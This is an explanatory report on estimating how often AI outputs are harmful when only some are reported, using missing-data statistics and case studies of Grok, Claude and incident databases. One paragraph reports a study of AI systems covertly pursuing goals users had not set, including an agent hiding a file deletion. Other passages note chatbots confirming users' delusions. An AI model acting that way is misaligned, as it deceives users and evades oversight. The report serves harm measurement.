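# Estimating how often AI outputs are harmful when only some are reported

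## What user reports record and what a rate of harm requires

Companies that run AI chatbots, image generators and similar systems learn about harmful outputs mainly by scanning for them with software and by receiving reports from people. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) calls these methods proactive detection and reactive user reporting in its description of the Claude.ai chatbot. People choose whether to report an output they see, and most never report anything. Estimating the share of all outputs that are harmful from the reported ones is therefore a missing-data problem, and statisticians describe such problems with terms that go back to a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin.

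Suppose a provider logs 10 million conversations, receives reports on 50,000 of them, checks every report and confirms 5,000 as harmful. Then at least 5,000 of the 10 million conversations were harmful. The total also depends on how many of the 9.95 million unreported conversations were harmful, and nobody checked those.

The table sets out the notation, counting each conversation as one output.

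| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Y | Harm indicator: 1 if an output is harmful under a stated definition, 0 if not | Known for the 50,000 checked conversations |
| R | Report indicator: 1 if a user or moderator reported the output, 0 if not | Known for all 10 million |
| x | Recorded features of the output, such as its language or the app it appeared in | Known for all 10 million |
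| π | Harm rate: the share of all outputs, reported or not, that are harmful; π(x) is the share among outputs with features x | Unknown |
| e1 | Chance that a harmful output draws a report | Unknown |
| e0 | Chance that a harmless output draws a report | Unknown |
| γ | Reporting ratio, e1 divided by e0 | Unknown |

A γ of 20 means people are 20 times as likely to report a harmful output as a harmless one. A γ of 1 means they are equally likely to report either, and a γ below 1 means they are less likely to report a harmful output.

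The words "under a stated definition" matter because an output can breach one app's terms of service but not another's, so Y can differ between apps even for identical outputs. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, asked four AI companion apps how many reports from July to September 2025 they had confirmed as breaches of their own terms. According to eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, Character.AI confirmed 3,164 reports about pornography, 1,527 about child sexual exploitation and abuse, and 642 about self-harm. Chub AI, another of the four, has no count for pornography or self-harm because its terms mentioned neither.

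A rate of harm also depends on the unit being counted. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) gives the example of a hospital, where the total could be every prediction a model makes, every decision in which a clinician responds to one, or every patient encounter in which an AI system is active. A single stay can trigger hundreds of predictions, so the same injuries give a much lower rate per prediction than per encounter. Similarly, if a chatbot gives one dangerous reply in a conversation of forty replies, the rate is 1 in 40 by reply and 1 in 1 by conversation.

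### Who can see the total

Estimating a rate of harm requires knowing the number of outputs, which a provider can count but an outsider usually cannot. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out that a raw count of incidents combines people's readiness to report, the scale of use and the frequency of harm per use, and that outsiders rarely know how many conversations take place. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a paper on a public catalogue of failures by AI agents, states that the catalogue samples public disclosures rather than deployed systems or agent runs, so none of its counts estimates incidence or prevalence.

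Mengesha and colleagues also show that a public record can contain far fewer cases than plausibly occurred. They estimated how many conversations involved a chatbot encouraging, or failing to discourage, a US user who sought support over suicide or self-harm. Their estimates were about 2.4 million conversations for 2024 and 4 million for 2025. In the OECD's incident monitor, after removing duplicates and composite news stories, they found one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025. The estimates are rough. Nobody publishes the number of relevant conversations, so the researchers took OpenAI's figure that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and OpenAI's own tests of how often its models respond badly, and extended both to every other chatbot. Even with a large error in either figure, the recorded cases would be a tiny fraction of the total.

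Santoro treats the missing total as the central measurement problem, and for outsiders it may well be. His example of a field without the problem is self-driving cars, where regulators can divide crashes by miles driven. But that division also works because firms must report crashes, and a crash is hard to overlook. A chatbot provider that divides 50,000 reports by 10 million conversations knows the total but gets only the rate of *reports*, because the numerator omits harmful outputs that nobody reported.

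### Reviewed, unreviewed and never-false reports

What we can learn from a set of reports depends on how they were handled after they arrived. If someone has reviewed the reports, Y is known whenever R is 1. We can then calculate two shares of the total traffic. Outputs that are harmful and reported make up π × e1, and outputs that are harmless and reported make up (1 − π) × e0. The reports in the running example have been reviewed, with 5,000 in one group and 45,000 in the other. We use the reviewer's verdict as Y, and any mistakes in review add to the difficulties discussed here.

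When reports haven't been reviewed, the analyst sees only the combined share of correct reports and false alarms. Much published data has this limitation. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company's table sorts notices by the violation the reporter alleged. On review, some of the reported content broke a different rule and some broke none. Anyone who reads the table as a count of harmful outputs therefore counts content that broke no rule as harmful.

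Some methods assume that reports are never false, which amounts to setting e0 to zero. Every reported output then counts as harmful, while the unreported ones are a mixture of harmful and harmless. Statisticians call data of this form positive-unlabelled. The assumption is badly wrong for the 50,000 raw reports in the example, since reviewers dismissed nine in ten of them. An analyst can make it approximately true by keeping only the 5,000 confirmed cases as the labelled group and returning the 45,000 dismissed ones to the unlabelled pool. This discards the information that those 45,000 were harmless, which is sometimes worth doing in order to use methods built for positive-unlabelled data.

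### Why silence is ambiguous

An unreported output may be harmless, or it may be harmful but unreported because the user did not notice the harm, did not care, could not find the report button or wanted the harmful output. The log records R = 0 in either case.

Researchers in other fields faced this difficulty long before it arose in AI. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, study the phone and app services that residents of New York and Chicago use to report fallen trees and broken streets. A neighbourhood with few reports may have few problems, or many problems and residents who seldom report them. Researchers on policing and health care call this ambiguity the benchmark problem. Liu and colleagues resolve it by using duplicate reports. The first report of a fallen tree establishes that the tree is there, and the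 rate of later reports about it shows how readily people in that area report. They also prove that, in their model, nobody can separate the two explanations without the duplicates. A private conversation with a chatbot normally has only one human witness, so such duplicates are rare.

How an analyst codes unreported conversations also matters. *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness* (Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova, 2024) contrasts ordinary missing data, where a blank cell shows that a value is absent, with under-reporting, where the missing value is recorded as zero. For example, American government health records often show no medical claims for people with private insurance, whether or not they saw a doctor. A safety team that stores "confirmed harm: 0" for every unreported conversation creates the second, worse kind of data. Leaving Y blank wherever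 R is 0 at least shows that 9.95 million values are unknown.

### Three kinds of missingness

Whether those blanks distort the estimate depends on why they are blank. The usual classification of missing data starts from Rubin's 1976 paper, although *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (2013) notes that Rubin did not mention "missing completely at random" there. It also notes that later authors have used "missing at random" in two senses. Here the term describes the process that produces the blanks, and "missing" refers to Y.

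Values are missing completely at random when the chance of observing Y is the same for every output, regardless of its harm or features. This would hold if the 50,000 reports came from moderators who flagged every two-hundredth conversation by serial number. The confirmed share of those reports, one in ten, would then be a fair estimate of π.

Missing at random is a weaker condition. Despite its name, it allows the chance of observing Y to vary with the recorded features x, but among outputs with the same x, that chance must not depend on Y. For example, a provider's phone app might show a report button beside every reply while its website puts the button in a menu, so that phone users report 1% of outputs and website users 0.1%, whether or not the outputs are harmful. If harm is more common on the phone, the pooled reports overstate π because phone conversations are over-represented among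 them. On each platform, however, the confirmed share is right, and weighting the two shares by each platform's traffic recovers the overall rate. The condition is prominent in statistics because, as *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) recounts, Rubin showed that it is the weakest simple condition under which an analyst can ignore the process that made the data go missing.

The remaining possibility is that Y is missing not at random (MNAR), meaning that the chance of observing Y depends on Y itself, even among outputs with the same recorded features. Suppose two people ask the same app the same medical question in the same language. One gets sound advice and files no report. The other gets dangerous advice, learns from a pharmacist that it was dangerous, and files a report. The two conversations have the same recorded features and differ only in whether the advice was harmful.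 In the notation above, γ = 1 at every x if Y is missing at random, and γ differs from 1 for at least some x under MNAR.

User reports look like a clear case of data missing not at random (MNAR), because a report button is meant to make reporting depend on harm. The most similar well-studied case is customer ratings. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) starts from the observation that whether customers leave a rating depends on the rating they would have left, with people at the extremes more likely to respond than people in the middle.

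### What it means for a rate to be identifiable

A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the observable data determines it uniquely, so that unlimited data would reveal it. In *Identifiability of Normal and Normal Mixture Models With Nonignorable Missing Data*, Miao, Ding and Geng (2015) call a model identifiable if no two different versions of it produce the same observed data. To show that a quantity is not identifiable, it is enough to find two versions of the model that produce the same observed data but give different values for the quantity.

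Take a small service with 1,000 outputs a day, where reviewers confirm 10 reports as harmful and dismiss 10.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs | 20 | 200 |
| Harmful outputs with a report | 10 (e1 = 50%) | 10 (e1 = 5%) |
| Harmless outputs | 980 | 800 |
| Harmless outputs with a report | 10 (e0 ≈ 1.0%) | 10 (e0 = 1.25%) |
| Outputs without a report | 980 | 980 |
| Reporting ratio γ | 49 | 4 |
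| Harm rate π | 2% | 20% |

The service records 10 confirmed reports, 10 dismissed reports and 980 unreported outputs under either model, even though the harm rates differ tenfold. Running it for a thousand days multiplies every count by a thousand but makes the two columns no easier to tell apart.

A small sample causes a different problem. Suppose the same service checks 100 outputs drawn at random and finds 2 harmful. The rate is identifiable, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 7%. If the service checks 10,000 and finds 200 harmful, the interval narrows to roughly 1.7% to 2.3%. More data makes an estimate more precise, but only a different kind of data or a further assumption can settle the choice between Model A and Model B.

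A plausible assumption about the form of the reporting process does not always settle it either. Miao and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is a number that follows a bell curve, and the chance of observing it follows the logistic curve used in regression. The observed data are the same whether the average outcome is 1 and higher values are more likely to appear, or the average is 2 and higher values are less likely to appear.

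### Exclusion restrictions

The standard way to break such ties is an exclusion restriction, which separates harm from reporting by assuming that some variable has no direct effect on one of them. The restriction takes two forms.

An instrument is a variable that affects whether harm is reported but is unrelated to whether it occurred. *On Doubly Robust Estimation with Nonignorable Missing Data Using Instrumental Variables* (Sun, Miao and Wickramarachchi, 2023) uses interviewer experience as the instrument in a household survey of HIV in Botswana. About 19% of the adults contacted had no final HIV status, mostly because they refused the test. An experienced interviewer may persuade more people to take the test but does not affect whether they carry the virus. Similarly, an AI provider could show a more prominent report button to a random half of its users. The harm rate would be the same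 in both halves, so any difference in confirmed reports would come from reporting alone. An instrument helps but is not enough by itself to determine the harm rate, since Sun and colleagues count six unknowns and only five observable quantities when the outcome and instrument are both yes-or-no.

A shadow variable, by contrast, is related to harm but has no effect on reporting once harm is accounted for. *Identification, Doubly Robust Estimation, and Semiparametric Efficiency Theory of Nonignorable Missing Data* (2015) gives the example of a home's current value, which some owners decline to state, with the original purchase price as the shadow variable. For a chatbot, the obvious candidate is an automated harm score that users never see. Confirmed reports would show the distribution of scores among harmful outputs, and dismissed reports would show it among harmless ones. The mixture of these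 two distributions that matches the scores of unreported outputs would give the share of those outputs that are harmful. The condition that Chen and colleagues derive implies that this works for a yes-or-no Y whenever the two distributions differ.

The terminology can be confusing because some authors, including Miao and colleagues, use "instrumental variable" for what this report calls a shadow variable.

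The harm score is also an example of how easily an exclusion restriction can fail. Chen and colleagues concede that one cannot test the assumption directly with the observed data, and that a model's assessment of a conversation may reflect the user's willingness to respond as well as the quality of the service. A more specific worry with harmful outputs is that classifiers and users both detect blatant harm easily but tend to miss subtle harm. Unreported harmful outputs would then have lower scores than confirmed ones, and an analyst who relied on the score would undercount them.

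## How harm changes the chance that an output is reported

To report a harmful output, a person has to notice the harm, trace it to the AI system, want to report it and find a way to do so. The probability that a harmful output is reported, e1, is roughly the product of the chances of passing these four steps, each measured among the people who passed the step before. A moderator then decides whether to accept the report, but e1 doesn't include that decision. Users also report harmless outputs, for example when they resent a refusal or disbelieve a correct answer, and e0 is the probability that a harmless output is reported.

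The table applies this to three kinds of harmful output. The percentages are invented, and e0 is 0.5%. The calculations leave out cases where someone reports a harmful output for a reason unrelated to the harm.

| | Wrong medicine dose in a plausible answer | Violent image that nobody asked for | Sexualised image of a real person, made on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices the harm | 10% | 95% | 100% |
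| Traces it to the AI | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Wants to report it | 30% | 30% | 0.2% |
| Finds a way to report it | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Reporting probability e1 | 1.35% | 14.25% | 0.1% |
| Reporting ratio γ | 2.7 | 28.5 | 0.2 |

If the three kinds were equally common, violent images would make up a third of the harmful outputs but about 91% of the correct reports. The overall e1 would be 5.2%, and it would change whenever the mix of harms changed, even if users behaved the same way.

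### Noticing the harm and tracing it to the AI

People notice a violent image at once, but they are much less likely to notice when an AI has given them a false belief, because anyone who doubted the answer would not hold the belief. Harms that an AI conceals are also harder to notice. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X for screenshots and shared links of conversations in which AI systems covertly pursued goals their users had not set, or did something close to it. Among 183,420 transcripts, they found 698 such incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. A user had to spot something wrong before posting a transcript, so an agent that deleted files and successfully hid the deletion would be missing from the count.

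Harm is easy to trace to an AI system when it happens inside the conversation and harder to trace once the output has left it. A person who loses money to a cloned voice over the phone may not know that software produced the voice, let alone whose software. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that more than a third of the incidents since 2023 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of press reports, involved an unknown developer. Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database, told Booth that when scams circulate on Facebook or Instagram, the coverage implicates Meta but doesn't identify the tool the scammers used.

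### Ratings of conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on whether users object to harmful conversations. They studied "disempowerment" on Anthropic's Claude.ai, meaning conversations that lead users to false beliefs, to value judgements that are not their own, or to actions that conflict with their values. They mainly measured the *potential* for each of these, because a transcript seldom shows what a user truly values. In a severe case of reality distortion potential, for instance, the assistant confirms a user's delusion about a government plot.

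The sample was 1,499,397 conversations drawn at random from consumer traffic between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out irrelevant conversations, such as routine coding, and those in which the user had malicious intent. That left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35% of the sample. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded each one as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of the three kinds of potential. Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of the full sample, or about 1,140 conversations. The other two kinds were rarer at the severe level, but each still appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000.

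To check the grading, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, which cover the three kinds of potential and four contributing factors such as emotional attachment. Opus 4.5 chose the same level as the person in 74% of the 350 comparisons and came within one level in 96%. To check the screen, Sharma and colleagues ran both models on 5,000 other conversations. The screen discarded about 12% of those that Opus 4.5 graded moderate or severe on any scale.

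These checks leave the 0.076% rather uncertain. If Opus 4.5 wrongly graded 1% of the 110,233 conversations as severe, that would produce about 1,100 errors, nearly the whole count of severe conversations. A check of fifty conversations, chosen to over-represent severe cases, cannot rule out an error rate that small. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as high-precision estimates.

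They then looked at conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which Anthropic keeps for longer than ordinary traffic. This sample had 563,612 interactions from October 2024 to November 2025, and 79.8% of the ratings were positive. For each of the three kinds of potential, interactions at the moderate or severe level got a thumbs-up more often than that baseline.

When the transcript showed that the potential harm had occurred, ratings differed by type of harm. Users who had adopted a false belief still gave a thumbs-up more often than the baseline, and most of those whom Sharma and colleagues identified as having acted on such a belief expressed no regret. Ratings were well below the baseline when users had acted or judged against their own values, because those users often expressed regret. In one pattern, a user sent a message that Claude had drafted and then wrote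 "it wasn't me".

A thumbs-down is only a proxy for a report, because people also give one to dull answers, broken code and refusals that were right on safety grounds. The ratings apply to whole conversations, so a thumbs-up may be for a good reply that followed a bad one.

Even for thumbs-down, γ cannot be calculated from the study. Here γ is the product of two ratios. The first is the share of harmful conversations that get any rating, divided by the same share for harmless ones. The second is the share of thumbs-down among rated harmful conversations, divided by the share among rated harmless ones. Sharma and colleagues measured the second ratio, and it is below 1 for conversations with disempowerment potential. The first is unknown because they do not report the share of conversations that users rate, and it cannot be inferred from their monthly samples, which are almost equal in size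 by design.

γ may well be above 1. The screen let through 21.6% of the rated conversations but only 7.35% of the random traffic. Part of that gap may be because the two samples come from different periods, and the screen also lets through many personal conversations in which nothing harmful happened. Still, if users rated harmful conversations three times as often as harmless ones, and gave a thumbs-down to 15% of the harmful ones they rated and 20% of the harmless ones, γ would be 3 × 15/20 = 2.25, even though users were more pleased with the harmful conversations they rated than with the harmless ones.

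In the rated data, moderate and severe potential became more common over the period, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not conclude that it rose across all traffic, because users choose whether to leave ratings and the group who do may have changed. One of their explanations is that better models gave users fewer basic failures to complain about. Suppose 100 ratings include 5 harmful conversations and 40 complaints about broken code, and a better model removes 30 of the complaints. The harmful share of ratings rises from 5% to 7.1%, even though there are still 5 harmful conversations.

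Users may also have become more willing to disclose that they were vulnerable. A shift towards riskier topics explains only part of the rise, since the rates also went up within those topics. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it built over several months, so Sharma and colleagues doubt that the releases alone explain it.

### Users who want the harm, and victims who are not users

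Sharma and colleagues screened out malicious users, which excluded the conversations least likely to be reported, because someone who asked for a harmful output and received it has no reason to report it.

Grok, the chatbot built into X, is the best-documented case. The Independent reported that on 29 December 2025 Grok gained a feature that let users alter photos of real people, including by removing their clothes. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made over the next 11 days. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the group classed 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as sexualised. The New York Times (2026) reported that 101 of the sampled images were sexualised images of children. Scaling up from the sample gives an estimate of about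 3 million sexualised images, including some 23,000 of children. The group could sample the images directly, so these figures don't depend on reports.

The Center did not assess consent, so the 65% is not a rate of non-consensual images (Particle.news, *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*). *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) uses a narrower definition, non-consensual intimate imagery, and finds it in about 3% of some 50,000 image conversations. Of those requests, 60% asked for a more revealing picture of the person and 42% asked Grok to remove clothing or add nudity, which leaves little doubt that the users wanted the result.

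The people harmed were those shown in the pictures, and not all of them were celebrities. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, describes a lawsuit by three teenagers in Tennessee in which abusers had taken one plaintiff's school yearbook and homecoming photos. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, describe a similar case at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, where students made nude images of female classmates who had never used the app and so would not have been helped by a report button inside it.

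A victim's ability to report an image depends on where it is shared. Anyone who sees an image on X can report the post, whether or not they are the person depicted. An image made in Grok's standalone app and shared privately may never reach anyone who objects to it. For the same model and the same kind of image, γ could therefore be well above 1 on X and close to zero in the app.

### Finding a channel and getting a report accepted

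A feedback button beside each reply is better suited to reporting a single shocking answer than harm that builds up over months. Jiao and colleagues discuss a 14-year-old who formed a relationship with a chatbot persona over several months and died by suicide. They observe that such harm can occur without any single turn crossing a safety threshold. The death also meant that the person best placed to report the harm could no longer do so.

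Some laws make serious harm more likely to be reported than minor harm. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 require developers to report certain incidents to the authorities, but Booth notes that only the most serious or safety-critical ones meet the threshold.

A moderator's decision depends partly on whether the harm is visible in the material under review. A moderator cannot tell from a nude image whether the person in it consented, and a false medical claim looks like a true one to a moderator without medical training. Moderators probably also disagree more about borderline cases than about blatant ones. The validation by Sharma and colleagues suggests this, since the model and the human labeller differed in about a quarter of comparisons but by more than one level in only 4%.

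Jiao and colleagues had pairs of researchers code incidents involving children. The pairs agreed only moderately on whether a case carried a plausible risk of worse harm (a kappa of 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Neither result comes from moderators at work, so both are suggestive at best. If moderators do behave this way, most of the harmful outputs they wrongly dismiss, which then enter the data as Y = 0, will be mild.

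### Selection in public incident databases

For a harm to reach a public database, a journalist also has to cover it and somebody has to submit the coverage. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed the 962 incidents and 4,743 press reports that the AI Incident Database held in March 2025. Most contributors had submitted a single report, while a handful, mostly current or former editors, had submitted hundreds. The paper cautions that sampling bias heavily affects any statistics from the database. The database also merges all coverage of one event into one entry, so an entry may represent a single wrongful arrest or many images.

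Mengesha and colleagues note that databases built on news coverage over-represent acute, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent chronic and diffuse harm. Of the 1,331 incidents that Jiao and colleagues coded, 316 involved the sexualisation of a child and 79 involved addiction or compulsive use. Jiao and colleagues advise against concluding that sexualisation is the greater problem, because dependency builds up in private and rarely produces a reportable event.

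Growth in these counts is also ambiguous. Atherton attributes part of the recent rise in the AI Incident Database to greater media scrutiny. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the monthly number of incidents in their transcripts grew 4.9-fold from the first month to the last, while posts discussing the subject grew only 1.7-fold, so general interest does not explain the whole increase. But the number of AI agents in use and people's readiness to post transcripts may both have grown faster than the discussion, so the finding does not show that agents misbehaved more often per task.

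### The direction depends on the type of harm

Harm can make an AI output more or less likely to be reported, but statistical methods for estimating π often assume that the direction of this effect is known and always the same. γ is probably well above 1 when the output shocks the person who sees it or when the user comes to regret it. It should be close to 1 when nobody notices the harm, since a harmful answer that looks harmless will be reported about as often as a harmless one. It can fall below 1 when the user asked for the harmful output or is pleased to have a delusion confirmed.

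The evidence for this is uneven. The Claude ratings show opposite directions for regretted and unregretted harm, but only among people who chose to rate. For requested images, the argument rests on users' evident motives because there is no count of reports to compare with the estimated number of images. Even so, it would be unwise to assume that harm changes the chance of a report in a single direction when all types of harm are pooled. That assumption is safer for a single type, such as violent images that nobody requested.

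### Can an ordinary variable separate harm from reporting?

With a valid exclusion restriction, we would not need to know whether harm makes reporting more or less likely. This would require a variable that providers already record and that is either an instrument, which affects reporting but is unrelated to harm, or a shadow variable, which is related to reporting only through harm. The obvious candidates are language, topic, user experience and interface, but each plausibly affects both harm and reporting directly.

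Language is probably not a valid instrument, even if a provider offers its report form in English and French but not in Khmer. Developers have far more training data and run far more safety tests in English than in Khmer, so harmful replies are probably more common in the languages where reporting is hard. Language is not a valid shadow variable either, because without a form in Khmer, a Khmer speaker is less likely than an English speaker to report the same harmful answer.

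Topic is too closely tied to harm to be an instrument. In the random Claude traffic, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. This association makes topic a more natural shadow variable, but topic also affects whether users notice a harm. A programmer learns that code is faulty when it fails to run, but a user may never find out that a chatbot was wrong to call their partner a narcissist.

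Experienced users know where the report button is and whether anyone answers reports. They also use the product differently. Sharma and colleagues suggest that longer exposure to Claude may make people more comfortable being vulnerable or seeking advice, and they found more disempowerment potential in conversations where users were vulnerable. Comparing new and experienced users would therefore mix a difference in reporting with a difference in harm.

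X restricted Grok's image feature on 14 January 2026, but the standalone app reportedly kept undressing people in photos (Engadget, *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*). Virginia made a similar allegation in a lawsuit of 23 November 2026 (AsiaOne, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images*, 2026). The company replied that it tests and adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics. If these accounts of the app are right, Grok's two interfaces differed both in how much harm they produced and in how many people could see and report it.

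The resulting error can be large. Suppose users report confirmed harm in 0.10% of outputs on a provider's phone app and 0.05% on its website. An analyst who treats the interface as an instrument assumes that harm is equally common on both, and concludes that phone users report it twice as readily. But the figures would be the same if phone users encountered harm twice as often and reported it just as readily as website users.

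Comparing phone and website users within one language and topic would remove some of the difference in harm, but not differences that the log doesn't record, such as how distressed people are when they use their phones. Comparing reports before and after a redesign of the report button looks more promising, provided nothing else changed at the same time. But providers often ship several changes together, and Sharma and colleagues point out that a new model can change who uses the product, who leaves feedback and how people behave.

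Even without a randomised report button, an exclusion restriction might hold for one narrow harm in one product, but the analyst would have to use knowledge of that product to justify it.

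## Why reports alone leave the rate open, and how far it can be bounded

Let r1 be the share of all outputs with a confirmed report and r0 the share with a dismissed one. In the running example, r1 is 0.05% and r0 is 0.45%. The unreported share is whatever remains, so r1 and r0 hold everything the counts can reveal. They depend on the harm rate and the two reporting probabilities:

r1 = π × e1

r0 = (1 − π) × e0

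These two equations have three unknowns, and π is not identifiable from them. For any harm rate π between r1 and 1 − r0, the reporting probabilities e1 = r1/π and e0 = r0/(1 − π) reproduce the observed r1 and r0 exactly. Both are valid probabilities because π is at least r1 and 1 − π is at least r0, so neither exceeds 1. Every harm rate from 0.05% to 99.55% therefore fits the data perfectly, while a rate outside that range would need a reporting probability above 100%.

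Without review, the analyst knows only the sum r1 + r0, here 0.5%, and even a harm rate of 0% or 100% is consistent with that sum. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) uses such reports to compare how often a group reports with how often the whole population does. Suppose a group reports at 1.5 times the average rate. If members who have not experienced the harm report at the average rate, and members who have experienced it report at twice that rate, then half of the group has experienced the harm. But the paper notes that reporting data cannot directly supply those two rates.

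### One harm rate for each reporting ratio

Dividing the first equation by the second gives a formula for the odds of harm, meaning the number of harmful outputs per harmless one:

π / (1 − π) = (r1 / r0) / γ

In the example, r1/r0 is 1/9. If γ is 10, the odds of harm are 1/90, or one harmful conversation for every 90 harmless ones, so π is 1/91, or about 1.1%. The table gives the result for other values of γ. Its last two columns recompute e1 as r1/π and e0 as r0/(1 − π), and dividing e1 by e0 gives the row's γ.

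| γ | Harm rate π | Harmful conversations | e1 | e0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 (smallest possible) | 99.55% | 9,955,000 | 0.05% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 35.7% | 3,570,000 | 0.14% | 0.70% |
| 1 | 10% | 1,000,000 | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 110,000 | 4.55% | 0.455% |
| 100 | 0.11% | 11,100 | 45.05% | 0.4505% |
| 222 (largest possible) | 0.05% | 5,000 | 100% | 0.4502% |

γ cannot exceed about 222 because at that point users report every harmful conversation. When harm is rare, π is almost inversely proportional to γ, so an analyst who overestimates γ tenfold underestimates the harm rate about tenfold.

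### Recorded features do not help by themselves

Providers also record features x, such as language, but these do not supply the missing information, because the same two equations hold separately at each x, with their own π(x), e1(x) and e0(x). Miao and colleagues make the general point that the data determine the distribution of the observed outcomes at each x, which is not enough to determine the distribution of all outcomes.

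With 20 languages, for example, the reports supply 40 numbers for 60 unknowns. If γ is the same in every language, 41 unknowns remain, one more than the reports can determine. If e1 and e0 are both the same in every language, only 22 remain, and the equations usually have a single solution. But that assumption makes language a shadow variable, which it probably is not.

### Bounds that need no assumption

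Statisticians call a range like 0.05% to 99.55% Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski. The harm rate is at the bottom of the range if every unreported conversation is harmless and at the top if every one is harmful. The width of the range is always the unreported share, here 99.5%, so doubling the number of reports would reduce it only to 99%.

Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, studied the same problem with tests in place of reports. By 6 April 2020, Illinois had tested about 0.5% of its population, which matches the reporting rate in the running example. Without an assumption about untested people, the bounds on the share infected were more than 99 percentage points apart.

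Sampling error is tiny by comparison. With 10 million conversations, a 95% confidence interval for r1 runs from about 0.049% to 0.051%.

### Assuming that harm makes a report more likely

Suppose harmful outputs are at least as likely to be reported as harmless ones, so that γ is at least 1. By the odds formula, the odds of harm are then at most r1/r0, so the harm rate π is at most r1/(r1 + r0). That fraction is the share of reports confirmed as harmful, 5,000 out of 50,000, so the harm rate is at most 10%.

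Manski and Molinari make the equivalent assumption for COVID-19, that infection was at least as common among tested people as among untested people. They found it credible because people usually needed symptoms or contact with a known case to get a test. A stronger assumption of the same kind lowers the upper bound further. In *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, Stoye (2020) calculated that at most 16.9% of Italians had been infected by 24 April 2020 if infection did not reduce the odds of being tested. The upper bound fell to 9.4% if infection at least doubled those odds, and to 5.1% if it multiplied them by five or more. In the running example, the harm rate would be at most 5.3% if γ were at least 2.

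Using features such as platform can change this bound, but not the assumption-free one. Suppose the phone app has 2 million conversations and 40,000 reports, of which reviewers confirm 12%, and the website has 8 million conversations and 10,000 reports, of which they confirm 2%. If γ is at least 1 on each platform, the harm rate is at most 12% on the phone app and 2% on the website. Weighting these limits by traffic gives an overall limit of 4%, compared with 10% from the pooled reports. With other numbers, the platform-by-platform limit can be higher than the pooled one, for instance if the website has few reports but reviewers confirm most of them.

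Mistakes in review also change the upper limit, by an amount that depends on how the analyst describes them. Suppose reviewers never confirm a harmless output but recognise only 70% of the harmful ones they see. The 5,000 confirmed cases then imply about 7,100 harmful outputs among the reports, and the upper limit rises from 10% to 14.3%. Manski and Molinari instead assumed that between 10% and 40% of negative test results were wrong. Under that assumption, as many as 18,000 of the 45,000 dismissed reports would concern harmful outputs, and the upper limit would rise to 46%. Stoye objects that this assumption would keep the upper limit from ever falling below 40%, even if every test came back negative. The objection also applies to content review, so it's better to start from the share of harmful outputs that reviewers catch.

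### Why the 10% limit fails for harms that users like

The 10% limit is wrong if γ is below 1, as it may be when users ask for a harmful image or are pleased to have a delusion confirmed. In the table, a γ of 0.2 gives a harm rate of 35.7%. Stoye restricts his own analysis to ratios of at least 1 but notes that lower values may suit other settings, such as a test that carries a stigma. A user who asked for an illegal image has a stronger reason than stigma not to report it, because the report would be evidence against them.

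Reviewers could easily miss the problem, because users rarely report harmful outputs they like. Suppose 20,000 of the 10 million conversations contain shocking images that nobody requested, and users report 24% of them. Another 2 million contain harmful images made on request, and users report one in 10,000. Reviewers would then confirm 4,800 reports of unrequested images and only 200 of requested ones. The confirmed share would still be 10%, but the true harm rate would be 20.2%, about twice the supposed maximum.

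The analyst can fix this by applying the assumption only to the type of harm it fits. If Y is 1 only for unrequested shocking images, the upper limit is 4,800 out of 50,000, or 9.6%, which is valid but far above the true rate of 0.2%. For the requested images, the analyst can use the assumption-free bounds or argue for a lower minimum for γ.

### Trying a range of reporting ratios

An analyst who cannot estimate γ can still calculate the harm rate for each plausible value, an approach called sensitivity analysis. *Semiparametric regression for repeated outcomes with nonignorable nonresponse* (Rotnitzky, Robins and Scharfstein, 1998) recommends it for studies in which people's missing answers depend on what the answers would have been, and applies it to an AIDS clinical trial. The method treats the strength of that dependence as known, estimates the quantity of interest, and repeats the calculation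 over a range of plausible strengths. In the running example, if γ is between 2 and 20, the harm rate is between 0.55% and 5.3%. Unlike a confidence interval, this range of harm rates does not shrink as traffic grows.

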